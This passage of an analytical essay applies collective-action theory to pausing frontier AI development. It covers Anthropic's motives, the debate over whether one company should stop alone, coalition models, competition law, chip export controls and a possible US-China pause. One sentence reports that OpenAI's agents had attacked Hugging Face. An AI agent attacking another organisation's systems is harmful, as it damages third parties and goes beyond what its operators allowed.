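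Recruitment is another private reward, or what Olson calls a selective incentive. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's success, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates may praise its safety practices in order to fit in. But losing the trust of people who fear AI is clearly a danger for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. On the first day of trading,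 more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

Anthropic may also be trying to shape the law. Democrats had just won a majority in the House of Representatives, and their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority. Anthropic makes the longer wait in the proposed law look feasible by already practising a short one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown, and a leader loses least from a rule that slows everyone. Still, the proposed law would make Anthropic wait much longer than it has chosen to, and Amodei wants states to remain free to impose stricter rules in most areas. A company that wanted only to hold back its competitors could have asked for a law that burdened it less.

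The most cynical explanation is publicity. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had simply finished training a set of models and was due for a break anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, though the embedded evaluators, or employees willing to speak up, might notice. Publicity explains the summer pause less well, because Anthropic did not reveal that pause until about a month after the incidents.

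Some of these motives are consistent with Olson's theory. Reputation, recruits and security raise Anthropic's own gain from acting, which makes his condition easier to meet. But they mainly give it reason for restraint that is visible, brief and good for the product, and much less reason to accept a long delay that would let its rivals overtake it.

### How rivals responded

The leaders of three of Anthropic's rivals agreed with the September essay within hours, according to Trent: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Agreeing committed them to little, because most of the plan required everyone to slow down together. OpenAI had also endorsed the employees' request for tools to pace AI development, according to a headline listed by The AI Daily Brief.

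OpenAI paused some of its training before Anthropic did, but after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Altman has also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. A delay would postpone the money it would raise and the scrutiny of public shareholders, but a private company can train models just as fast as a listed one. In early December Rojas noted that OpenAI and Google had kept up frequent model updates.

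There is better evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's less demanding practices. Eleven other companies have adopted safety policies similar to its first one. Less than three weeks after Amodei's September essay, six companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed in the White House Accord to let external auditors or evaluators examine their controls. Government pressure may have mattered more than Anthropic's example, but the six companies did commit to a milder form of a practice that Anthropic had adopted alone, which was to give evaluators a permanent place inside the company.

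Mowshowitz doubts that this is a good trade. Anthropic encourages its rivals to adopt better safety practices partly by staying at the front, but staying there also pushes them to build more capable AI sooner. Amodei acknowledges this tension and concedes in a footnote that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one. This weakens the argument that Anthropic must lead to make others safer.

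### How investors responded

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, though they should have fallen if restraint is expensive. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be a gain of $70 billion. If the delay caused the rise, shareholders profited from restraint, and Olson's condition was easy to meet.

One morning's trading is poor evidence of that. The shares had been volatile since they were first sold at $83 earlier that month, and had briefly fallen below that price the week before. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have moved the price in either direction. Investors may also have been relieved that the delay was short, or thought that better security would prevent an expensive accident.

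The reaction shows that a six-week delay doesn't necessarily frighten investors, but not how they would respond to a six-month delay, which might make Anthropic lose its lead. The Straits Times saw the choice of 14 days over 60 to 90 as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies, and Karpf noted in September that Amodei's fears had not been enough to delay the company's listing. Now that the shares trade publicly, anyone who wants Anthropic to wait longer can see each day how investors value its future profits, but the share price doesn't measure how much those investors would pay to stay alive.

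## The dispute over whether one leading company should stop alone

Some of Anthropic's critics think it should stop building more capable models, whatever its rivals do. In his essay *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander named this position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA, and argued against it. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, which contains three demands. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors. A country that comes to take alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries continue.

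Alexander's definition also says that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. Irving calls this a strawman and says that Alexander admits as much deep in the essay. Irving instead proposes a conditional pause, with a plan to resume training if nobody follows. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the company should stop for good or pause to see whether others follow.

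### The premises

Alexander divides strategies into Plan A, a worldwide pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. The central idea of Plan C is that the careful companies build up a lead and then use it to work on safety. Alexander prefers Plan A but doubts it will happen, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on carrying out Plan C well. The next table gives the main steps of his argument, as Mowshowitz summarises them, with Mowshowitz's replies.

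| Alexander's premise | What it concerns | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Many actions that make a worldwide pause likelier reduce the chance of surviving a race | Risk reduction | True in general, but often false of the particular actions |
| A pause would be best but probably won't happen | Risk reduction | True, and Alexander's strongest point |
| People should work for a pause while preparing for a race | Risk reduction and lost influence | True for the world as a whole, but not obviously for each person or group |
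| Telling careful people to stop ruins the chance of a well-run race | Lost influence | Extreme versions might, but reasonable ones probably help even then |
| SURA makes even a worldwide pause less likely | Risk reduction, through the signal | Quitting while raising the alarm obviously works |

Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of four beliefs. Three of them concern the risk reduction from stopping: that racing uses up valuable time, that resignations help bring about a pause, and that alignment is close to hopeless, at least during a race, which would make a careful company's lead worth little. The fourth, that racing is wrong in itself, doesn't concern the stake, the risk reduction or lost influence. Mowshowitz replies that SURA could be right even if all four were false, because the list isn't exhaustive.

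None of these premises concerns the size of the stake. Both sides think extinction would be terrible, and they disagree about which choice makes it less likely. A simple formula shows where they part. Let p be the chance of a worldwide pause if the company carries on, a the chance that humanity survives with a pause, and r the chance that it survives a race. Suppose that stopping raises p by d but lowers r by l, because less careful companies then lead the race. Stopping improves humanity's overall chance if

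d(a − r) > (1 − p − d)l

The left side is the gain from making a pause more likely, and the right side is the harm done if the race continues anyway. The stake would multiply both sides equally, so it cancels. If p is 10% and a is 95% (both figures are invented), stopping has to raise the chance of a pause by at least the following amounts.

| Chance of surviving a race | If stopping lowers it by 1 point | If stopping lowers it by 5 points |
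|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.5 points | 15 points |
| 20% | 1.2 points | 5.6 points |

Someone who expects a race to end badly can therefore favour stopping even if it would affect governments only slightly, while someone more hopeful about alignment would need to expect a large effect. If Mowshowitz is right that a sensible stop would improve even a race, l is negative and stopping is justified even if it has no effect on governments. If Alexander is right that SURA makes a pause less likely and a race more dangerous, no figures in the table would justify it. The formula leaves out the company's lost profits, which would weigh against stopping in Olson's condition.

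### What a stop would do

If one company stopped, the direct delay would probably be short. If Anthropic's lead is less than a month, as CA23 predicts, a runner-up that kept its present speed would reach the same point less than a month after Anthropic would have. But nobody has seen how rivals behave when the leader stops.

A stop would also send a signal to governments and the public, and the best evidence for this comes from one person's resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that, unlike after earlier resignations, important staff still at the company publicly endorsed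 the warning. The episode supports SURA's claim that quitting can raise awareness, but it also supports Alexander's side a little, because people who had stayed gave the warning more force.

It is much less clear that the resignation changed what anyone did. Within a week, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described a rare agreement among the major companies. But on the day news of the resignation spread, The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) already reported that industry leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown and that recent bills would suspend AI progress until federal oversight was in place. Anthropic had said in June that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, 2026). So the resignation may have sped up a change that was already happening.

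A company's decision to stop should be a stronger signal than a resignation because it costs far more. A company that only wants to look responsible can easily make statements, but few would give up billions of dollars in revenue over a danger they didn't believe in. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that he believes AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A permanent halt by Anthropic would therefore suggest that the people who know its models best had lost that belief, while a six-week delay to improve security would not.

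Whether governments would respond to one company's pause is conjecture. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, followed by hard bargaining over an international slowdown. A pause by one company would show China what that company thinks, but not what the US government will do. The Soviet nuclear test moratorium, which the United States never joined, is a discouraging precedent.

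The third effect is the movement of staff, computing power and customers to rivals. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander on this. Precautions such as monitoring a model during training, or delaying when something looks dangerous, are expensive, and Decker thinks companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some power over the market. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The economics is plausible, because a company that barely covers its costs has little to spare for safety. But it is a prediction. No leading AI company has stopped for long enough to show how many of its engineers or customers would leave. (Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker promises that this had no influence on the views in it.)

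How much staff and computing power would move elsewhere depends on the kind of stop. If Anthropic closed, its staff would need new jobs and its suppliers would sell the computing power to someone else. Under Irving's conditional pause, the company would keep its staff and could go on selling its existing models, at least until rivals' models became much better. Irving adds that a company pausing alone can define the pause to fit its own teams, which disrupts its work less than a definition negotiated with everyone else.

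A company that stopped alone would gradually lose influence over policy and over its competitors' safety practices as its models aged. CA23 considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed but grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A company that stopped might also learn less about safety. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to judge risks, and the ability to hold capabilities back when necessary. Stopping would hold capabilities back, but it might slow progress in safety and make risks harder to judge if researchers no longer had the newest models to study.

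### Whether taking part is wrong in itself

Some supporters of SURA don't think the case for stopping should depend on rivals. Häggström holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, "and do so unconditionally". He compares Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop the car. After reading about the 14-day wait, he raised the lower speed from 50 to 85.

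Häggström's principle still depends partly on consequences, because it requires a company to take any chance of delay. If Alexander is right that a careful company can gain more time for safety by staying in the race, the principle might require it to stay. This difficulty is easy to miss in the car analogy because a company that stops, unlike a driver who brakes, is still in danger from its rivals.

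A stricter argument is that one must not help build something likely to kill everyone, even if stopping changes nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that judging acts only by their results makes it too obvious that George should accept, because it ignores the difference between what George does and what he fails to prevent.

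The strict argument is strongest against the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. If five companies are racing and any that left would be replaced immediately, each can truthfully say that its own departure would save nobody. Yet together they may kill everyone, and it seems wrong that none of them should be to blame. Vitalik, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related point with a version of the Golden Rule, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. If every company refused to build dangerous AI, there would be none, whereas if every company followed Plan C, they would all race, each believing it was the good one. Vitalik borrows Alexander's own distinction between methods that favour whoever is right, such as logical debate, and methods that serve both sides equally well, such as violence, and he puts racing in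 the second group.

But the rule doesn't settle what to do about people who won't follow it. Alexander, whom Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, replies that he also wants a bargain, first among governments and, failing that, among the most careful companies. He rejects surrender by the better side once bargaining has failed. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and he wouldn't ask a country to give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

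These comparisons leave out what makes AI different. Ukraine's defence doesn't threaten to kill everyone, and a country can deter its enemies with nuclear weapons that it never uses, but a company in the AI race has to build the dangerous technology and hope it does no harm. Pace's analogies include this danger. In one, a militia plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, a country races to stockpile enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, planning to seize power before a worse country does. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the worse group should reward the other group or punish it too.

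Most readers will favor punishment, but both examples assume a government strong enough to stop everybody. Stopping everybody is Plan A, which Alexander supports. Pace's last example is closer to the real choice. A company that has worked on AI safety is now turning to building a doomsday device, arguing that its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety than its competitor's. It is natural for an employee to quit, but less so if quitting would leave the device with someone more likely to set it off.

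That possibility is the hardest case for an absolute prohibition. In the earlier example, where a careless rival builds first, the risk rose from 10% to 15% when the careful company stopped. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the extra five points amount to 400 million expected deaths. It is hard to believe that a company should accept that increase to avoid taking part itself. But a company can hardly be trusted to estimate those five points, because it gains money and power if it concludes that it should continue.

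The argument is therefore most defensible when it imposes a heavy burden of proof. Mowshowitz, who doesn't consider himself a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), comes close to this when he says that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Having a slightly better safety record than the next company doesn't seem a good enough reason. The burden is lighter for someone who only tests models for dangerous behaviour, although under SURA, as Alexander defines it, that person should quit too.

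Olson's condition can't settle the moral argument over stopping alone, because it counts only the actor's own gain. If stopping doesn't lower the risk, that gain is zero and the condition fails, but the moral argument doesn't depend on the company gaining anything. Nor would meeting the condition prove a duty to stop, because something can be in a company's interest without being morally required. A clear conscience could count as part of the gain, and may explain why some employees leave, but it is a private good, which the person who quits enjoys even if everyone else is in as much danger as before.

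### Agreement, and what would change their minds

Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences are smaller than they appear. Alexander and his main critics all want governments to agree on a pause. If governments fail, Alexander would welcome a pause among careful companies, though he accepts Vitalik's point that they might not manage it. Vitalik says he has only medium confidence in his view. His alternatives to one company's lead include wider access to models, defences spread among many people, and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

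Alexander thinks four beliefs could justify SURA, so he would be swayed by strong evidence for them, such as evidence that alignment can't succeed during a race. Mowshowitz is very uncertain whether alignment can succeed under those conditions. He respects the people who think it is nearly hopeless but isn't fully convinced. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, so a serious sign that it could happen sooner would remove part of the case for waiting.

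Irving and Lifland say most clearly when they would reverse course. Irving would do so if nobody else joined the pause. Lifland would resume only if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Häggström would not change his position if a rival refused to pause, because his principle is unconditional.

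Amodei would stop if he no longer believed AI could be built safely. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet, but this doesn't meet Amodei's condition, since a company can lack a plan and still expect to find one. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world has reason enough to stop before anyone knows whether a plan exists.

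## The smallest group that would gain by supplying safety

Nearly everyone in the dispute over stopping alone would prefer several developers to stop together. Even if no single actor meets Olson's condition, a few might each gain by pausing together while the rest free-ride. The smallest such group is called the minimum profitable coalition.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Schelling (1973) called the size of this group k. He returned to the subject in his book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). When the paper was written, most professional hockey players refused to wear helmets, partly because they thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player told *Newsweek* that everyone would wear a helmet if the league required it, "and nobody would mind". Schelling noted that members of a coalition may be better off than if nobody had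 cooperated, even if they resent the free riders, who do better than they do.

The political scientist Russell Hardin connected k to Olson's theory in *Collective Action* (1982). According to student notes on the book at Wikisum, a group is privileged if k is 1, since one member then gains even by supplying the good alone, and intermediate if k is only slightly larger. Snidal applied the idea to states, arguing that a few of them acting together could replace a dominant power.

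### A coalition of four

Suppose ten developers are racing. A developer gives up 6 by pausing, and each developer that pauses makes all ten safer by an amount worth 2 to each. If m developers pause, each of them gains 2m − 6 and each of the others gains 2m.

| Developers that pause | Gain for each one that pauses | Gain for each one that continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
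| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 14 | – |

No developer would pause alone, because it would give up 6 for a benefit of 2. Three developers pausing together would break even, and four would each gain a net 2, so k, the size of the smallest group that would gain, is 4. If one developer valued each pause at 7 instead of 2, it would gain a net 1 by pausing alone, and the group would be privileged.

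A coalition of exactly four can hold together. If one member leaves, the other three only break even and have no reason to continue. The leaver would then get nothing, so it is better off staying, which gains it 2. The coalition holds only if each member believes the others would give up if it left. If they carried on out of habit or principle, the leaver would get 6.

Adding a fifth member makes everyone safer but the coalition less stable. Each of the five gains 4. If one leaves, the other four still gain 2 each and will probably continue, so the one that left gains 8. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, the remaining members can't punish a free rider by withdrawing their own contributions without harming themselves. The ten developers would gain 140 in total if they all paused, but only 56 if four did.

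Firm commitments could produce more safety. If the first four developers can't back out, perhaps because a law binds them, another four would gain 2 each by forming their own coalition. The last two would lose by joining, since each would give up 6 and the two together would add only 4 to each one's safety. Schelling drew the odd conclusion that a coalition can be too large, because it may leave too few outsiders to gain by forming another.

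### Lighthouses and whales

In this example k stays at 4 however many developers there are. Schelling's comparable case is a lighthouse. If enough shipowners share the cost, each of them gains, no matter how many other ships use the light. Similarly, if three companies would each gain from paying a third of the cost of a new alignment method, they would gain just as much if thirty others copied it.

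Whaling is different because an agreement by some whalers to catch fewer whales won't save the whales if enough others hunt without limit. The result depends on how many stay outside the agreement. A pause in AI development is similar if outsiders speed up in response. Suppose each developer that continues reduces everyone's safety by 0.5 once the others have paused. Then k rises from 4 to 5 with ten developers, and to 7 with twenty.

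The size of this group, k, also depends on the source of the danger. If each developer adds its own risk of an accident, a single large developer may lower the total risk enough to justify pausing, so k could be 1. If the danger comes from whoever first deploys a superintelligence, a pause achieves nothing until it includes everyone able to build one soon, so k equals the number of such developers and will grow as the technology spreads.

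### Why treaties are small or weak

Countries face an extra difficulty because no court or police force can make them keep a promise. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that countries join and obey only while it serves their interests. He found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the environmental resource in question.

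A simple case shows why. Suppose that each unit of effort by any country is worth 1 to every country, and that e units cost the country supplying them e²/2. A country acting alone supplies one unit. A coalition of m countries takes all its members' benefits into account, so each member supplies m units. A member's gain from the coalition's effort is then

m² − m²/2 = m²/2

If it leaves, the others reduce their effort to m − 1 units each and it goes back to supplying one, so its gain is

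(m − 1)² + 1/2

With three members, a member gets 4.5 whether it stays or leaves, so nobody gains by leaving. With four, a member gets 8 by staying and 9.5 by leaving, so the coalition shrinks to three. If there are ten countries, the three members and seven outsiders supply 16 units in total. That is not much more than the 10 they would supply without a treaty, and far below the 100 that would be best for everyone.

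Barrett's pessimism applies to large groups, so it is discouraging for climate change but much less so for AI, where only a handful of countries and companies are near the frontier. If only three countries matter, a coalition of three includes them all and supplies the optimal amount of safety.

Real environmental treaties have 25 member countries on average, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, which is much larger than the theory predicts. One explanation is that they demand little. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that free riding can persist even when every country has signed, because the members agree to do too little. The White House Accord resembles such a treaty, since six companies signed it and none had to slow down.

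Harstad has another explanation, based on treaties that limit emissions but not investment in clean technology. If a country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Short agreements discourage investment, because a country with more clean technology can expect to make larger cuts in the next round. The prospect of losing that investment gives countries a reason to join. This works only if the outsider wants to return, and a country that pulled ahead in AI while others paused might not want to.

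Karp and Simon (2012) also note in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that economists' belief in small coalitions rests on particular examples, including the calculation above. Larger coalitions can be stable if the cost of effort rises more slowly.

Barrett also finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the most, which is more troubling for AI. Members need severe penalties to deter free riding in those cases, and such penalties usually hurt the countries imposing them. The obvious penalty for breaking an AI pause is for everyone else to start racing again. That threat is hard to believe if racing might kill everyone, and it becomes less credible the more dangerous AI is.

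Members of the Montreal Protocol were willing to use its trade sanctions because they didn't want CFC production to move to countries that stayed out. An AI coalition would need a similar penalty that hurt free riders without increasing the danger to its own members. Refusing to sell advanced chips to free riders might qualify.

### Four possible coalitions

Computing power is the best available measure of who would have to join. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. Production of the most advanced chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia and other American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. South Korean companies make most of the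 specialised memory, and Japan supplies important equipment and materials.

| Coalition | What it covers | What outsiders could still do | What members would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | The leading models and most AI computing power | Chinese developers could catch up within months and then move ahead | Companies under American law |
| The leading American companies | The leading models, but not all the chips | The same, and American newcomers could hire staff and rent computing power | One another's training and research |
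| The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | The leading models and nearly all production of the most advanced chips | China could use chips it already has, smuggles in or makes itself | Where exported chips and machines end up |
| The United States and China | Nearly all frontier development | Other countries could build on published models, from further behind | Data centres in both countries, including secret ones |

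A pause by the United States alone would be the easiest to check, because the government could inspect American data centres without asking another government. But the American lead is short. Axios' *AI+ Government* cites a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier, while Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models in general are four months behind. If Chinese developers didn't depend on American progress, they would overtake the United States four to eight months into a pause.

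### Companies and competition law

The leading American companies could agree on a pause without waiting for Congress, but the agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

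Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead concedes that a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

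The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is greater if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and greatest if the companies make a formal agreement with each other. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as inspections and penalties, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

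These legal problems have already begun. Within two weeks of Amodei's September essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had conceded that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

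The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would spare each company the expense of its next training run and might let it charge more for its existing models. That would make restraint cheaper for the companies at their customers' expense. In the earlier example, if pausing cost 3 instead of 6, two developers would be enough for a profitable coalition. So the coalitions that form most easily may be those that most resemble a cartel, and we can't tell from the size of k whether their members stay for safety or for profit.

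A narrower legal change would be safer than a broad exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which gives the views of a panel of competition lawyers and scholars. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. Such a letter could reassure the companies, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general could also still sue.

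Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of danger, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The law would also bind companies that had refused to join an agreement. But the US government would then have to decide, again, whether the United States gains by holding back while China continues.

### Chip-making allies and export controls

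Export controls could shrink the coalition needed for a pause by limiting what outsiders can do. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that a shortage of computing power, caused by both the controls and a lack of capital, is holding back Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups.

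Suppose China is eight months behind the United States. If it continued at its present speed during an American pause, it would catch up in eight months. If chip controls halved its speed, it would need 16 months, so the United States could pause for twice as long without losing its lead. With a four-month gap, the same controls would extend the possible pause from four months to eight. Progress doesn't depend only on chips, so the real effect would probably be smaller, especially if Chinese developers learned to do more with the chips they had.

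The United States needs its allies for this because Chinese companies could otherwise buy what they need from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan. The group would also have to know where chips go after they are sold. According to a U.S. Congress (2025) hearing transcript, the proposed Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to report their location and American companies to tell the government when they detect smuggling. Tracking chips would be much easier than inspecting a Chinese laboratory, but it wouldn't reveal what China was doing with its own chips.

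The controls also encourage China to make more of those chips. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the Biden administration's restrictions pushed Chinese companies to build their own complete supply chain and weakened American influence over the market. It welcomes President Trump's decision to let American companies resume selling AI chips to China, and accuses Anthropic of opposing the sales out of self-interest. Anthropic does benefit when its Chinese rivals lack computing power, just as American chipmakers benefit from selling to them. If the piece is right about the supply chain, the controls gain time now but will be less useful in a later pause.

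A stronger objection is that controls make China more afraid of losing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links the controls to a belief among American policymakers that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. If Chinese leaders think the United States wants a permanent advantage, they have more reason to race and less reason to trust an American pause.

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a wider gap can help or hinder a pause. At parity, China will join a pause if the harm from catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the value of victory, but an American lead of 0.2 raises that threshold to 3.6 times. Above 3.6, the lead means that neither country needs to trust the other, whereas at parity they need trust until the ratio reaches 8.9. So controls help if China's leaders already consider loss of control much worse than defeat, but hinder an agreement if they consider it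 only somewhat worse. The model leaves out the possibility that the controls themselves convince Beijing that defeat would be ruinous.

The United States could use its export controls in a bargain, offering to sell China more chips in return for a pause that it could verify. If China broke its promise, the sales would stop, which is a more believable penalty than a threat to start racing again. But chips already delivered would keep working, so the United States would have to spread out the deliveries. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, allies have less reason to give up sales to China for a policy that Washington may trade away. The United States might therefore have to include its allies in the bargain.

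### The United States and China

A coalition of just the United States and China could stop nearly all frontier development. A joint pause should also cost each country less than pausing alone, because neither would lose ground to the other. Suppose it cost each country $5 trillion in delayed growth. On the earlier valuations, the United States would gain if the pause lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.15 percentage points, and China would gain if it lowered the risk by 0.2 to 0.45 points. The United States would need a reduction of about 0.9 points to justify pausing alone at a cost of $30 trillion. A joint pause would also remove more of the risk, particularly if the danger comes from whoever deploys first.

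Having only two members also helps keep the agreement stable. If either leaves, the pause ends, as with the coalition of four. In Barrett's account, two patient countries that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain full cooperation even if they can renegotiate, but three or more may not be able to. If one of several members cheats, the others may prefer to forgive it and carry on, whereas in a group of two the victim has nobody left to cooperate with.

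This reasoning assumes that the victim will have another chance to respond. If a country could secretly build a superintelligence and win permanently, the threat to end the pause afterwards would not deter it. That makes an early agreement easier to sustain than a late one, as Abraham and colleagues also found. The countries would also need to detect cheating quickly. If inspectors caught a violation within a month, the cheater would gain at most a month's progress, but a month's progress will be worth more as AI speeds up AI research.

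Large data centres are hard to hide, because satellites can see them and they use a lot of electricity. It is harder to tell from outside whether their chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Evaluators with permanent access, like those Anthropic has let in, could find out, but neither government would readily admit the other's inspectors. The two countries would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic named these in June as requirements for any credible pause.

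The United States and China could begin a pause without other countries, but it might not last many years unless they joined. Developers elsewhere could keep building on published models, and as chips became cheaper, more of them would be able to reach the frontier. Washington and Beijing could offer countries that joined access to chips and the best existing models, much as the Montreal Protocol combined trade sanctions with aid for poorer countries.

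According to Axios, Bessent has said that the United States and China would establish some kind of AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because the United States is ahead. The lead may give China a reason to negotiate, but it also gives the United States more to lose from a pause that lets China catch up. An agreement could preserve the gap by slowing both countries at the same rate. China would then have to accept staying behind, and would probably want something in return, such as chips or a share in the benefits of American AI.
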